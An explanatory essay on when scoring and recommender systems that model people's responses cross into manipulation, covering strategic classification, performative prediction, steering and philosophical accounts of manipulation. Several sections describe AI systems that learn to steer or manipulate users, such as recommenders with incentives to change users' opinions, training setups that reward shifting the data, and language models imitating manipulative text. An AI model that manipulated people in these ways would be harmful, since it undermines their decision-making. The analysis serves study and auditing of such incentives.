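# When optimizing a system through a model of human response counts as manipulation

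## How scoring systems anticipate and change the people they score

A scoring system turns facts about a person into a number or grade that others use to decide whether to lend to her, hire her, admit her to a school or show her work to an audience. People who know that a score decides their case often try to raise it. Researchers have developed ways to design scoring rules that account for this reaction in advance. Predicting how people will respond can make a fair incentive work better, but it can also help an organisation exploit weaknesses that it has learned to predict, and the two uses may look much alike from the outside.

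### A lender and its applicants

Suppose a lender publishes its rule for approving loans. Every applicant starts with 100 points and loses one for each $100 of card debt, and the lender approves anyone who keeps at least 70. The points are the *score*. Card debt is a *feature*, a recorded fact about a person that goes into the score. The lender wants borrowers who will repay, and in its records people who owe $3,000 or less usually do.

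An applicant who owes $4,000 has 60 points and wants a loan that is worth $300 to her. She can work overtime to pay off $1,000 of the debt, a sacrifice equivalent to losing $200, or she can pay a $30 fee to move $1,000 to a store card that the lender does not check. Either step brings her to 70 points, which is enough to get the loan. Overtime leaves her $100 better off and the transfer leaves her $270 better off, so the transfer is her *best response*. A best response is the change that gives a person the most benefit after subtracting its *cost*, which includes money, time and trouble. The transfer does nothing for the lender, because she still owes $4,000. If the lender starts checking store cards too, the transfer earns no points and paying off the debt becomes her best response. The new rule changes what she does even though her wishes and means stay the same.

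The lender commits to a rule, the applicants see it, and then they respond. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. Moving first helps the lender because it can work out how applicants would respond to each rule it might announce. To do this, it needs a *response model*, a description of how people change when the system changes, which it can either assume or learn from data. In lending and well beyond it, the *designer* is the person or organisation that chooses the scoring system and its objective, and the *subjects* are the people whom the system scores, advises or ranks.

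Real credit rules are less open than this one. FICO, which says nearly all American lenders use its scores, publishes the weight of each broad category: 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, and 10% each for new credit and credit mix. An applicant cannot compute her score from these weights, but she can guess which changes would raise it. Podimata (2025) notes in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* that people adapt to decision rules even though they seldom have full information about them. Some of these adaptations are artificial. According to *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), even creditworthy Americans routinely open a certain number of credit lines within a certain period to raise their scores.

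### Strategic classification and performative prediction

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this situation as a formal game. It founded the field of the same name, which studies classifiers whose subjects alter their features to get a better result. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier f that labels each person +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The other, Contestant, has features x and picks new features x′ to maximise f(x′) − c(x, x′), where c is the cost of the change. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so he changes his features only if he can gain acceptance at a cost below 2. Jury aims to give each contestant the verdict that his original features deserved. In the paper's opening example, the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but parents who learn that an admissions office counts books can fill an attic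 with unread ones. Jury's defence is to anticipate such changes and adjust the threshold. If every applicant to the lender can hide $1,000 of debt on a store card, the lender can raise its pass mark from 70 to 80, so that someone with $4,000 of debt can no longer pass through a transfer alone. This hurts the borrower who owes $2,500 and was always a good risk, since she must now hide debt as well or go without the loan.

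Performative prediction is prediction that changes the data or outcomes it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that judges an applicant risky and therefore charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. This happens without anyone trying to beat the system, whereas in strategic classification, a special case of performative prediction, the data shift because subjects respond to the rule in their own interest. In the paper's notation, a model with settings θ produces its own distribution of data, D(θ), and its designer should count its errors on D(θ), not on the data from before its release. A prediction can also make itself false. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation service that sends so many drivers leaving a concert down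 the fastest road that it stops being the fastest. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) discusses a more serious case, hospital models whose forecast of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the worry that predictions change what they predict to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the activity it described and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can allow for this effect. As long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will still come true after publication. But a forecaster who can allow for his influence can also use it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner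 point out that a model's errors can fall either because it fits people better as they are or because it changes them in ways that make them easier to predict. They call the latter *steering*. The term is neutral, and it also applies to any other case where a designer does better on its objective by changing its subjects instead of predicting them better.

All of this depends on how well the designer knows the subjects. Much of the early work assumed that everyone calculates a best response. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) instead measured how hard it was for people to change their behavior. They ran an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, using a smartphone app that imitated the digital lenders spreading through poorer countries, which turn records of phone use into credit scores. They randomly offered participants money to change particular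 habits, and found that outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts easier than calls. They then promised people up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Telling participants how the rule worked cut the performance of standard methods by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for a method that took the measured difficulty into account. This is good evidence that a designer can learn a usable response model, at least for small rewards and habits as easy to change as these.

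People also miscalculate, so *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) adds three well-known biases to the response model: people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, judge results against a personal reference point, and overrate small chances. An applicant far below the pass mark may give up even when the effort would be worthwhile. A lender that has raised its mark to 80 to offset transfers that most applicants never make will needlessly turn away good borrowers. Lv and colleagues want the better model to avoid such errors, which is a respectable use. But a designer who wanted to profit from people's misjudgements of their own interests could use the same model just as well.

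### Two senses of "manipulation"

In most work on strategic classification, manipulation is something subjects do. The word in the title of the Kenyan study refers to phone users who change their habits to fool an algorithm, and Lv and colleagues write of agents who "strategically manipulate their features". Philosophers mostly use the word for something one person does to another, and writers on AI have extended that use to machines. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommender system, trained to keep people watching, that draws them into a long video series. The viewers lose interest but continue because they have already spent hours on it.

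The two senses differ in who manipulates whom. An applicant who hides her debt on a store card is manipulating the lender. If the lender learns that nervous applicants accept more expensive loans when a clock on the screen counts down to an invented deadline, and adds the clock, it is manipulating the applicant. The moral question arises when the designer manipulates the subject, so from here on *manipulation* means only that. When subjects change their own features, it is *gaming* if the score rises but the quality it stands for stays the same, as when the applicant hides her debt. It is *improvement* if both rise, as when she pays the debt off. As *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) explains, the classical theory assumed that people's responses change their features but not their underlying qualification, so later researchers have had to add improvement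 to the theory.

Gaming a scoring system is not necessarily wrong. Hardt and colleagues describe it as using methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules but bring an unintended advantage, and a borrower who faces an inflated pass mark may have little choice but to do so. Whether subjects game a system also doesn't determine whether its designer manipulates them, because a designer can use an easily gamed rule honestly or exploit people with a rule that nobody can game.

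### Persuasion, incentive, manipulation and coercion

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. Designers of scores also need to distinguish it from incentives. A manager who wants an employee to work on Saturday could use any of the four. He uses rational persuasion if he explains that a delivery is due and only she can drive the forklift. He uses an incentive if he offers her double pay. He manipulates her if he lets her believe, falsely, that her colleagues have begun to call her lazy, and he coerces her if he threatens to sack her unless she comes in.

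These cases differ in what the manager changes. Persuasion gives the employee facts that bear on her choice. Double pay makes one option more attractive and the threat makes the other ruinous, but in both cases she can see what her options are. The lie about her colleagues leaves her options unchanged but damages how she chooses between them. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), says that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". As a working description, manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and is open to the charge of misusing someone's decision-making. What counts as misuse is still disputed, and the main candidates are bypassing reason, trickery and pressure.

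The borders between incentives, coercion and manipulation are not sharp. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, whose work the encyclopedia surveys, say coercion involves incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them, so a large enough reward or penalty may count as coercion. An incentive can also be combined with manipulation. For example, the manager's offer of double pay might be real, but the claim that it expires in five minutes might be false.

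The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the identification question, whether something is manipulation, from the evaluation question, whether it is wrong. An interrogator who plays on a terrorist's emotions to find a hidden bomb is plainly manipulating him, but most people would forgive it. Identification is harder when a surgeon chooses to say that 90% of patients survive an operation, rather than that 10% die, because the first wording wins more consent. People who agree that the operation is the right choice still disagree about whether she has manipulated anyone. The two questions should be kept separate because someone who counts every influence except rational persuasion and coercion as manipulation, and condemns all manipulation, must also condemn offering double pay for Saturday work.

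### Why prediction alone cannot be the fault

Modeling how people will respond does not in itself treat them as machinery, since every incentive relies on a prediction of this kind. A shop cuts its prices because it expects customers to come, and a library charges for late books because it expects readers to bring them back. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which pupils may fail to graduate and spend extra resources on them, hoping the prediction will turn out false. Setting an incentive without any idea of how people will respond would make it less likely to work, but no more respectful. The lender that checks store cards and the lender that installs the countdown clock both predict their applicants' behavior accurately, so accuracy does not distinguish them.

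A designer can still be guilty of manipulation even though some influence is unavoidable, since any published rule rewards something. A lender, for example, cannot avoid shaping its applicants' behaviour, but it is responsible for how it shapes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about "nudges" (small changes in how a choice appears) with the example of a man on a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into somebody. He is still not entitled to bump a rival for a job out through the closing doors.

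Anyone judging a particular system needs to look beyond its predictions to how the designer uses them. The first question is whether the system's objective rewards changing people or only predicting them. If it rewards changing them, the next question is whether it influences them by giving them reasons or by bypassing their reasoning. An open incentive can still be objectionable if its purpose is not one the designer may properly pursue, its terms are bad, or people cannot refuse it. It may also fail to make anyone better at what it is supposed to measure. Some systems, including software trained on its users' reactions, steer people although nobody planned it, so judging them requires deciding how much intention matters. It makes sense to ask whether the manipulation is wrong or unlawful, and what design change would end it, only after answering these questions.

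## Finding where the objective rewards changing people

A system's *objective* is the quantity its designer tries to maximize or minimize, such as the number of clicks or wrong predictions. To find out whether the objective rewards changing people, the designer can calculate how well a new version of the system would do if everybody stayed as they are, then repeat the calculation with people reacting to the new version. Any gain that appears only in the second calculation comes from changing people.

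### Separating learning from steering

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, write this comparison as a formula. Let φ stand for the model in use today and θ for the one that the designer is thinking of releasing. R(φ, θ) is the average error of the new model on people as they are under the old one. R(θ, θ) is its average error after its release, once people have reacted to it. This second quantity is the *performative risk*, PR(θ), and it splits into two parts:

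PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + (R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ))

The first part measures learning, or how well the new model fits the people on whom the designer already has data. The part in brackets measures steering, the change in error that comes from people's reaction. The reaction helps the designer if this part is negative and hurts if it is positive, as when applicants start to hide their debts. The formula holds for any numbers because R(φ, θ) cancels out. It is still useful because the designer can calculate the first part from old records, but needs a trial on real people or a response model to calculate the second.

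A designer who relies only on old records is doing what the paper calls ex-ante optimization. In ex-post optimization, the designer chooses a model by how it performs after people react. Hardt and colleagues list three ways to do this: randomized experiments, A/B tests (which show two versions to different groups and keep the better one) and explicit modeling of how the data will change. A firm's performative power, a measure of how far it can change its participants by changing its algorithm, limits how much it can gain by switching to ex-post optimization.

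The distinction also applies to objectives other than accuracy. On a video platform that earns money from viewing, learning means finding the videos people already like. Steering could mean recommending addictive videos, or rewarding creators whose videos are all alike so that their audiences become easier to predict.

### A forecast that changes how many students finish

Suppose that a college shows all the students on a course the same forecast θ, its estimate of the probability that each of them will finish. A hopeful forecast encourages them and a gloomy one puts them off, so that the share who finish is p = 0.1 + 0.8θ. The college judges its forecasts by their expected squared error. A student who finishes adds (1 − θ)² to the error and one who drops out adds θ², which gives an average of

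p(1 − θ)² + (1 − p)θ²

If the forecast in use today is 0.5, the two parts of the error for some possible new forecasts are as follows.

| New forecast θ | Share who finish | Learning part | Steering part | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 42% | 0.26 | −0.016 | 0.244 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 58% | 0.26 | −0.016 | 0.244 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.10 |

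A forecast of 0.5 is the only *calibrated* one, meaning that it matches the share of students who finish, but it also has the largest error. The college can cut its error from 0.25 to 0.10 by telling all its students that they are certain to finish, although this will be wrong for one student in ten. None of this gain comes from learning more about the students. If they had kept finishing at the same rate as under the old forecast, a forecast of 1 would have had an error of 0.50, twice the original error.

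Most training programs do not compare every possible forecast. They improve the current one in small steps, using the *gradient*, which is the slope of the error as the forecast rises. A positive gradient means that the program should lower the forecast, and a negative one that it should raise it. At θ = 0.6, where 58% of students finish, the gradient has two parts:

- With p held fixed at 0.58, the slope is 2(θ − p) = 2 × 0.02 = +0.04. This pulls the forecast down towards 0.5.
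- The error also depends on θ through p. It changes by 1 − 2θ = −0.2 for each unit of p, and p rises by 0.8 for each unit of θ, so this part is −0.2 × 0.8 = −0.16. It pushes the forecast up.

The total is −0.12, so the program raises the forecast and keeps raising it until the forecast reaches 1. A program that left out the second part would bring the forecast back to 0.5. Someone who can read the training code can therefore look for this second part. It can be estimated from data when there is no known formula like the one for p. For example, *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) describes an algorithm that starts with ordinary updates, collects new data after each release, and then uses the data to estimate both parts of the gradient.

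The college's objective rewards changing students whether or not the change helps them. If the forecast starts at 0.4, the two parts of the gradient are −0.04 and +0.16, so the program lowers the forecast until it reaches 0. Nine in ten students then drop out, and the error is again 0.10. Squared error rewards the college for making its students predictable, and they are equally predictable whether nearly all of them drop out or nearly all finish. If the objective were instead the number of students who finish, the college would still gain by steering them, but only by raising the forecast. Anyone judging a system therefore needs to find out whether its objective rewards changing people and, if so, which changes it rewards.

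Rewarding accuracy encourages honest forecasts when forecasters cannot influence the outcome. Squared error, for example, is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that such forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that when forecasts do influence outcomes, proper scoring rules can reward experts for changing the world with their predictions. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues find that the report with the best expected score then generally differs from what the expert believes after making it. In their simulations, the gap was often more than 5–10%. For yes-or-no questions with a limit on the expert's influence, they show how to design a scoring rule that brings the best report as close as desired to one the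 expert still believes after making it. They prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two possible answers.

Good calibration also doesn't show that a system leaves people alone. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can always find predictions that remain calibrated after publication, however people react to them. But in one of his examples, which is much like the college's, these predictions have the largest possible error. The probability of the event always stays within 0.01 of the forecast, so a forecast near 0.5 has an error of about 0.25, while a forecast of 0 or 1 has an error of only 0.01. Perdomo adds that someone looking at a calibrated forecaster's data might conclude that the forecasts had no influence and were just very good.

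A designer can estimate the steering part by testing a new model on old records, releasing it, and comparing the two errors. For the college's forecast of 1, these would be 0.50 and 0.10. People also change for other reasons. If the economy improved in the same month, more students might have finished anyway, so the designer should keep some of them on the old forecast as a control group. The result also depends on the starting point. Once a forecast of 1 is in use, the formula gives a steering part of zero for keeping it, even though that forecast is what makes 90% of students finish. An established system may therefore seem to do no steering because it changed people's behavior years ago. A better baseline is how people behaved before the system existed, or how similar people behave without it.

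### Training through people's best responses

In the college example, a formula gave the students' response. Loan applicants choose how to respond, so a designer who wants a gradient must calculate how their choices would shift with each small change in the rule. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) worked out a way to do this in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*.

The calculation begins with the same best response as the original strategic classification game, in which a person picks the new features x′ that maximize the verdict minus the cost of the change. Mathematicians write "the x′ that maximizes" as *argmax*. The training program then counts the classifier's errors on the features people would have after responding, instead of the features in its records. The classifier therefore enters the calculation twice, first to determine how people change and then to classify them on the result.

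The difficulty is that argmax can jump, and there is no slope at a jump. Suppose each extra point costs the loan applicant with 60 points $20, and the loan is worth $300 to her. She will raise her score to meet a pass mark of up to 75, but if the mark is any higher, she will stay at 60. The verdict causes a similar problem because it comes from the *sign function*, which turns every negative score into −1 and every positive score into +1. This function is flat everywhere except at the pass mark, so the program can't use its slope to tell which way to go.

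Levanon and Rosenfeld first replace the sign function with a smooth S-shaped curve:

σ(z) = ½√((z/τ + 1)² + 1) − ½√((z/τ − 1)² + 1)

z is the score measured from the pass mark, and τ controls how steep the curve is. As τ shrinks, the curve approaches the sign function. They chose this curve because the first half of its formula is convex (bowl-shaped) and the second half, including the minus sign, is concave (dome-shaped).

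Even after smoothing, benefit minus cost can have several peaks. An applicant might have one at her present score and another just past the pass mark. The program therefore guesses her response and replaces the bowl-shaped part of the curve with a straight line that touches it at that guess. If the cost is convex, the result is a single dome, and standard software can find its top. The program uses the top as its next guess and repeats the process until the answer settles. The last dome is the *concave proxy*, a stand-in for the applicant's real decision problem. Its top may be only a local peak of the original curve, so the program can miss a better response further away.

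The last step is the *backward pass*, in which the program works back from an error to the weights that caused it. The slope at the top of the dome is zero. If the classifier's weights change slightly, the top moves, and the program calculates how far by finding the move that keeps the slope at zero. It multiplies this movement by its effect on the classification error, just as the college example multiplied 0.8 by −0.2. It then adds the result to the ordinary gradient and updates the weights.

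Levanon and Rosenfeld tested the method on data about users of a large social network, some of whom were spammers. An ordinary classifier was 81% accurate when nobody changed their features. When users responded strategically, its accuracy fell to about 54%, barely better than chance. An older algorithm that anticipated responses but assumed a simpler cost function reached about 69% at best. The new method reached about 80%.

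The program simulated the responses in this experiment with nearly the same formula it used in training, so the experiment shows that the method works if the response model is right, but not that real spammers respond this way. A wrong response model can be worse than none. In another test, on artificial data, people could move only along a certain curve. A version of the method that assumed they could move freely was right 52% of the time, while a classifier that ignored their responses was right 89% of the time. The method reached 98% after it learned the shape of the curve.

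### Learning to change what responses cost

The same method can adjust people's circumstances as well as the rule used to judge them. Levanon and Rosenfeld consider a bank that issues credit cards and also uses the number of cards a person holds to decide on loans. By setting its cards' fees, rates and conditions, the bank partly controls what it costs applicants to change that number. The extended version of the method optimizes the classifier and these costs together, with a penalty for moving the costs away from their original values. In a small artificial example, accuracy was about 72% with the original costs and 97% when the method could change them.

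This can be good for everyone. If the lender also ran the store card on which its applicant can hide her debt, and raised the transfer fee from $30 to $250, hiding the debt would leave her only $50 better off. Working overtime to pay it off would still leave her $100 better off, so she would do that instead. But the program would also make honest steps expensive if this separated good borrowers from bad ones. The basic formula penalizes a change for what it costs the designer, but not for what it costs the applicants. The paper also offers optional terms that protect applicants.

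A system that learns to set things such as fees, deadlines, waiting times or the number of steps in a form therefore needs closer examination than one that learns only a pass mark. A reviewer should list everything the system can adjust and check whether the gradient reaches each item through people's responses.

### Extending the method to neural networks

The 2021 method requires a score that is linear in whatever people can change, so that each extra unit of a feature always adds the same amount. Most neural networks don't meet this requirement. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) instead defines the best response as the least burdensome change that gets the person accepted, provided that the burden is smaller than the benefit of acceptance. It finds this change using *Lagrange multipliers*, which are adjustable penalties for breaking either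 of these two conditions. The program alternates between improving the change and raising the penalty for any condition that is still broken. If the final change doesn't meet both conditions, the method treats the person as making no change.

This method finds many responses that an older, cruder one misses. On a well-known credit dataset, the older method found a successful change for about 5% of people classified by a neural network, while the new one found a change for about 21%. A designer or auditor with a weak response model could therefore greatly underestimate how much a system will change people.

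Geary and colleagues also divide the gradient into the same two parts as in the college example. The *direct derivative* treats people's responses as fixed, and the *indirect derivative* accounts for how the rule changes them. They trained networks with and without the indirect part, using the same response model, so the comparison gives a fairly clean measure of what that part adds. On data about bank customers who might leave, accuracy after simulated responses was 85.5% with the indirect part and 81.3% without it. On the credit data, it was 64.2% with the indirect part and 60.8% without it. But on the mobile phone data, one of the nine datasets, including the indirect part reduced accuracy from 86.0% to 64.5%, and several of the other differences were very small. Of the four training methods compared, the one with the full gradient did best on six datasets, tied for first on one and lost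 on two. An indirect term in the code is therefore good evidence of what the designer was trying to do, but not of how much the term improved accuracy.

### Reading incentives from a causal diagram

Outsiders can rarely see a system's gradient, and sometimes there isn't one. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) start from the idea that one can roughly predict what a capable system will do by knowing what helps it reach its goal, without knowing how it works inside. To find out what helps, they draw a *causal influence diagram*, which has points for the system's decision, its objective (the *utility*) and other relevant facts, with arrows from causes to effects.

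In one of their examples, a lecturer who wants her students to do well in a test is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Her decision affects attendance, which affects the test results, so she has an incentive to control attendance. Illness affects attendance too, but no arrow leads from her decision to illness. She would benefit if she could keep everyone healthy, but neither option does that, so illness gives her no reason to choose one over the other.

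Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call this an *instrumental control incentive*, meaning an incentive to influence one thing as a way of achieving another. They define it for a system that already makes the best possible decisions. They imagine that some fact X had the value it would have had under a different decision, while everything else stayed the same. If this would change the expected utility under every optimal way of deciding, the system has an instrumental control incentive on X. They prove that such an incentive is possible if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to the utility, so checking whether it is possible doesn't require this calculation.

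The main example is a recommender system that chooses posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts influence a user's opinions, which influence what she clicks on later, so the system can affect its utility by changing her opinions. It might do better by showing posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users are easier to predict. Her original opinions also affect her clicks, but the posts cannot change what she thought before she saw them. A designer can sometimes remove the incentive to change her opinions by changing the objective so that it no longer depends on how the posts affect them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) takes this approach.

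In the college example, the arrow straight from the forecast to the squared error is the path for learning. A second path runs from the forecast to the students' confidence, then to whether they finish, and then to the error. If the college kept its forecast secret, the second path would disappear and only learning would remain.

The diagram's level of detail matters. A lender can get more people to accept its loans by lowering the interest rate or by adding a countdown to a false deadline. In a simple diagram, both decisions lead to acceptance and then to profit, so the lender has an incentive to control acceptance either way. In a more detailed diagram, the countdown leads to acceptance through panic, and the lower rate does so through the applicant's judgment that the loan is cheap. The added detail shows what the lender profits from changing in applicants, which is a first step toward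 deciding whether it is manipulating them.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot compare the strength of different incentives, so a trivial one looks the same as an overwhelming one. The method also requires knowing what causes what, and Carroll and colleagues point out that it is often unclear which points and arrows belong in the diagram of a real system. They also note that the period over which a system adds up its rewards can matter a great deal. A recommender cannot make anyone addicted with a single post, but one that counts clicks over a long series of posts has many chances to change its users and get more clicks later. A diagram with only one post and one click would not show this.

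A system can also harm people when it has no incentive to. If a feed of posts made people miserable but their misery didn't affect their clicks, no causal chain would run through their misery to the utility, so the system would have no incentive to cause it.

### Response terms that only correct for gaming

A response term in a system's objective does not prove that the designer benefits from changing people. In the spam experiment, changing features never turns a spammer into an honest user or the reverse, so all the changes are gaming. The response term only recovered the accuracy lost to gaming, bringing it back to about its level when nobody changed their features. The college, in contrast, does benefit from students' responses. It can reduce its error to 0.10 when they respond, but only to 0.25 if half of them would finish whatever it said.

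So a useful check is whether the designer does better with people who respond than it could with people who don't. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, use almost the same comparison to define incentive alignment. Their examples are services such as recommendation and search, whose users also want accurate predictions and may change their profiles to get them. In these cases a response term can help both sides. But their formal condition compares only the system's errors, not whether users are better off. The college's forecast of 0 could also count as a success under this comparison, because it reduces error by making nearly everyone drop out.

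A correction for gaming can still change people who have done nothing wrong. The 2021 paper gives an example with two groups, one qualified and one unqualified, whose scores lie just above and just below zero, respectively. Each unit of score costs 1 to gain, and acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection. If the designer sets the pass mark at 2, reaching it is just worthwhile for qualified people but not for unqualified people, so the classifier makes no mistakes. But the cost to qualified people is almost as large as their gain from acceptance. This cost is the rule's social burden, which accuracy does not measure.

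### Steering without a response term

A designer can also steer people with a system whose code contains no response term. One way is to retrain the system repeatedly, fitting a new model to the latest data each time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that if people's reactions are mild enough, retraining leads to a *performatively stable* model, one that looks like the best choice on the data it produces. They compare such models to echo chambers, because the data never give a reason to change them, even if another model would have a much smaller error after release.

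Suppose the college starts with a forecast of 0.9. Then 82% of students finish, so it lowers the forecast to 0.82 for the next class. That lowers the share who finish to 75.6%, and the college keeps updating until both figures settle at 0.5. Each update uses only the ordinary gradient, but the share of students who finish falls from 82% to 50%. The college's error rises along the way, so this is not steering in the strict sense. It would be if the students were slightly different, with p equal to 0.18 + 0.8θ. Retraining from a forecast of 0.5 would then raise the forecast to 0.9, and the error would fall from 0.25 to 0.09 because the students had changed, although no line of the code referred to their reaction.

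A/B testing can steer people more directly. Suppose the college, with its original students, shows a forecast of 0.5 to one class and 0.7 to another. In the first class, exactly half finish and the error is 0.25. In the second, 66% finish, so the forecast is slightly too high, but the error is only 0.226. The college keeps 0.7 and tests it against 0.9, which has a lower error of 0.154. The college can do this without knowing why the higher forecast has a lower error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe automatic versions of this process, which make small changes to a model, observe its performance after release, and adjust it in whichever direction improved performance.

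Automatic selection within a training procedure can have the same effect. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) examines *population-based training*, which trains many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of models from the best 20%. If the models influence the data on which they are scored, this step can favor those that have shifted the data to their advantage, even if the rule for training each model doesn't reward such a shift.

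Finding an incentive also doesn't show that the system acts on it. Carroll and colleagues note that a system may fail to pursue an incentive because it has too little data, training or capacity. Conversely, a language model can learn manipulative behavior by imitating text from the internet, even if its objective doesn't reward influencing anyone. They therefore recommend examining the whole training setup as well as the objective. For a scoring system, this includes the designer's release records of which versions it tried, on whom, and what results led it to keep one and drop another.

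## Testing whether the influence works through people's reasons

A system whose objective rewards changing people does not necessarily manipulate them. That also depends on whether they change in response to good reasons or to something that gets in the way of their reasoning. Philosophers disagree about where to draw this line. Robert Noggle and Shlomo Cohen, who have each written a recent book on the subject, even disagree about whether manipulation can be defined. *Manipulation*, by De Marco and Davies, announced a debate between the two for the September 2026 issue of the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, with commentaries by four more philosophers to follow in March 2027.

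An assessor can use each account of manipulation to form a question about a design without waiting for the result. For some designs, nearly all the accounts lead to the same answer.

### Four designs from one lender

Suppose that the lender also runs an app for managing debts and applying for loans. Four of its features will serve as test cases.

- A published score. The app shows the scoring rule and the reason for it, which is that people with more card debt default more often. Both are true.
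- A false deadline. A clock beside each loan offer counts down from ten minutes. The offer stays open afterwards, but a user can find this out only by letting the clock run out and risking the loan.
- A streak counter. The app counts how many days in a row a user has opened it, and goes back to zero if she misses one. Nothing else depends on the number. The lender added it because of *loss aversion*, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain.
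- A late-night message. The app sends each user an accurate loan offer at an hour when the lender's response model predicts that she will be tired, because tired people accept more often.

### Hidden and non-rational influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their 2019 explanation that people are not conscious of such influence and "couldn't easily become aware of" it. An assessor can therefore ask whether users could easily find out how a feature is influencing them. This account fits the late-night message especially well. A user can check every figure in the offer, but she can't see from her screen why it came at eleven at night. Since she doesn't know that the lender is counting on her tiredness, she has no special reason to wait until morning to decide.

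Yet people often manipulate each other openly. Nagging and guilt trips work even though they are hard to miss. Some philosophers reply that manipulators hide their intentions, even when their influence is open. According to Radim Belohrad, manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Gregory Whitfield requires only that they be able to deny their real intentions. But a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone makes it obvious what he wants. The streak counter is open too, since users can see the number and feel their own reluctance to lose it. If the lender added a note explaining loss aversion, many users might still open the app just to protect the number. So influence can be manipulative without being hidden, though hidden influence is still a good reason to suspect manipulation.

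A more general idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. If this means that the person doesn't deliberate at all, almost nothing qualifies. Subliminal advertising would, if it worked as people imagine, but even a tired borrower thinks about whether to take the loan. Too much qualifies if it means any influence other than giving reasons. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking frighten people without necessarily telling them anything new, yet they are not obviously manipulative. A job applicant dresses up for an interview to make a good impression, although his clothes that day are poor evidence of what he is like on others. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, points out that most of us would just call this dressing appropriately. All speech would also be manipulative on this definition, because tone of voice influences people too. Cohen notes that it can turn "Go on, do as you said!"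 into an order or a plea.

One could reply that feelings are sometimes part of good reasoning. A picture of a diseased lung may help a smoker take seriously a risk that he had known only as a percentage. This explains why the warning seems fair, but the assessor then needs a way to tell feelings that help people reason from feelings that don't.

### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone who adjusts another person's beliefs, desires and emotions as if they were levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to those that matter for the decision. Desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. On his account, manipulation is the attempt to move someone away from these ideals.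 In one of his examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may lay people off. The danger is real but has nothing to do with the visit. Jack mentions it because Jill will be easier to bully when she is anxious.

An assessor can ask whether the designer wants a feature to leave people with a false belief, a misplaced emotion or a desire that they themselves think mistaken. This distinguishes the smoking pictures from the false deadline. The smoker's fear fits the facts because smoking is dangerous, but the borrower's fear of missing the loan is misplaced because the offer isn't about to end.

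Other philosophers have proposed variations. For Claudia Mills, a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Anne Barnhill adds that the person's lapse is typically not in her own interest, so a streak counter that got people to practice a skill they wanted to learn would probably not count as manipulation. Philosophers also disagree about whose standard counts. Noggle goes by what the manipulator believes, so an employee who sincerely but wrongly thinks that an offer ends in ten minutes isn't manipulating customers by telling them so. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, on which the fault lies in the falsehood itself. An assessor who follows Noggle needs evidence of what the designer believed, such as internal messages, while one who follows Hanna can start by checking whether the offer ends when the timer runs out.

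Cohen argues that people can create false beliefs without manipulating anyone. In his example, a grumpy man tells a stranger that he has no idea whether the street leads to the market, to avoid a conversation. The stranger now falsely believes that the man doesn't know, but the man isn't trying to influence what he does. Cohen also quotes the medieval philosopher Maimonides, who thought that a teacher must sometimes give a rough and inaccurate account of something difficult in order to explain something easier. Similarly, a lender can leave complications out of its published explanation, as long as the simpler version helps people understand the rule. The false deadline is different because the lender chose it to make borrowers anxious.

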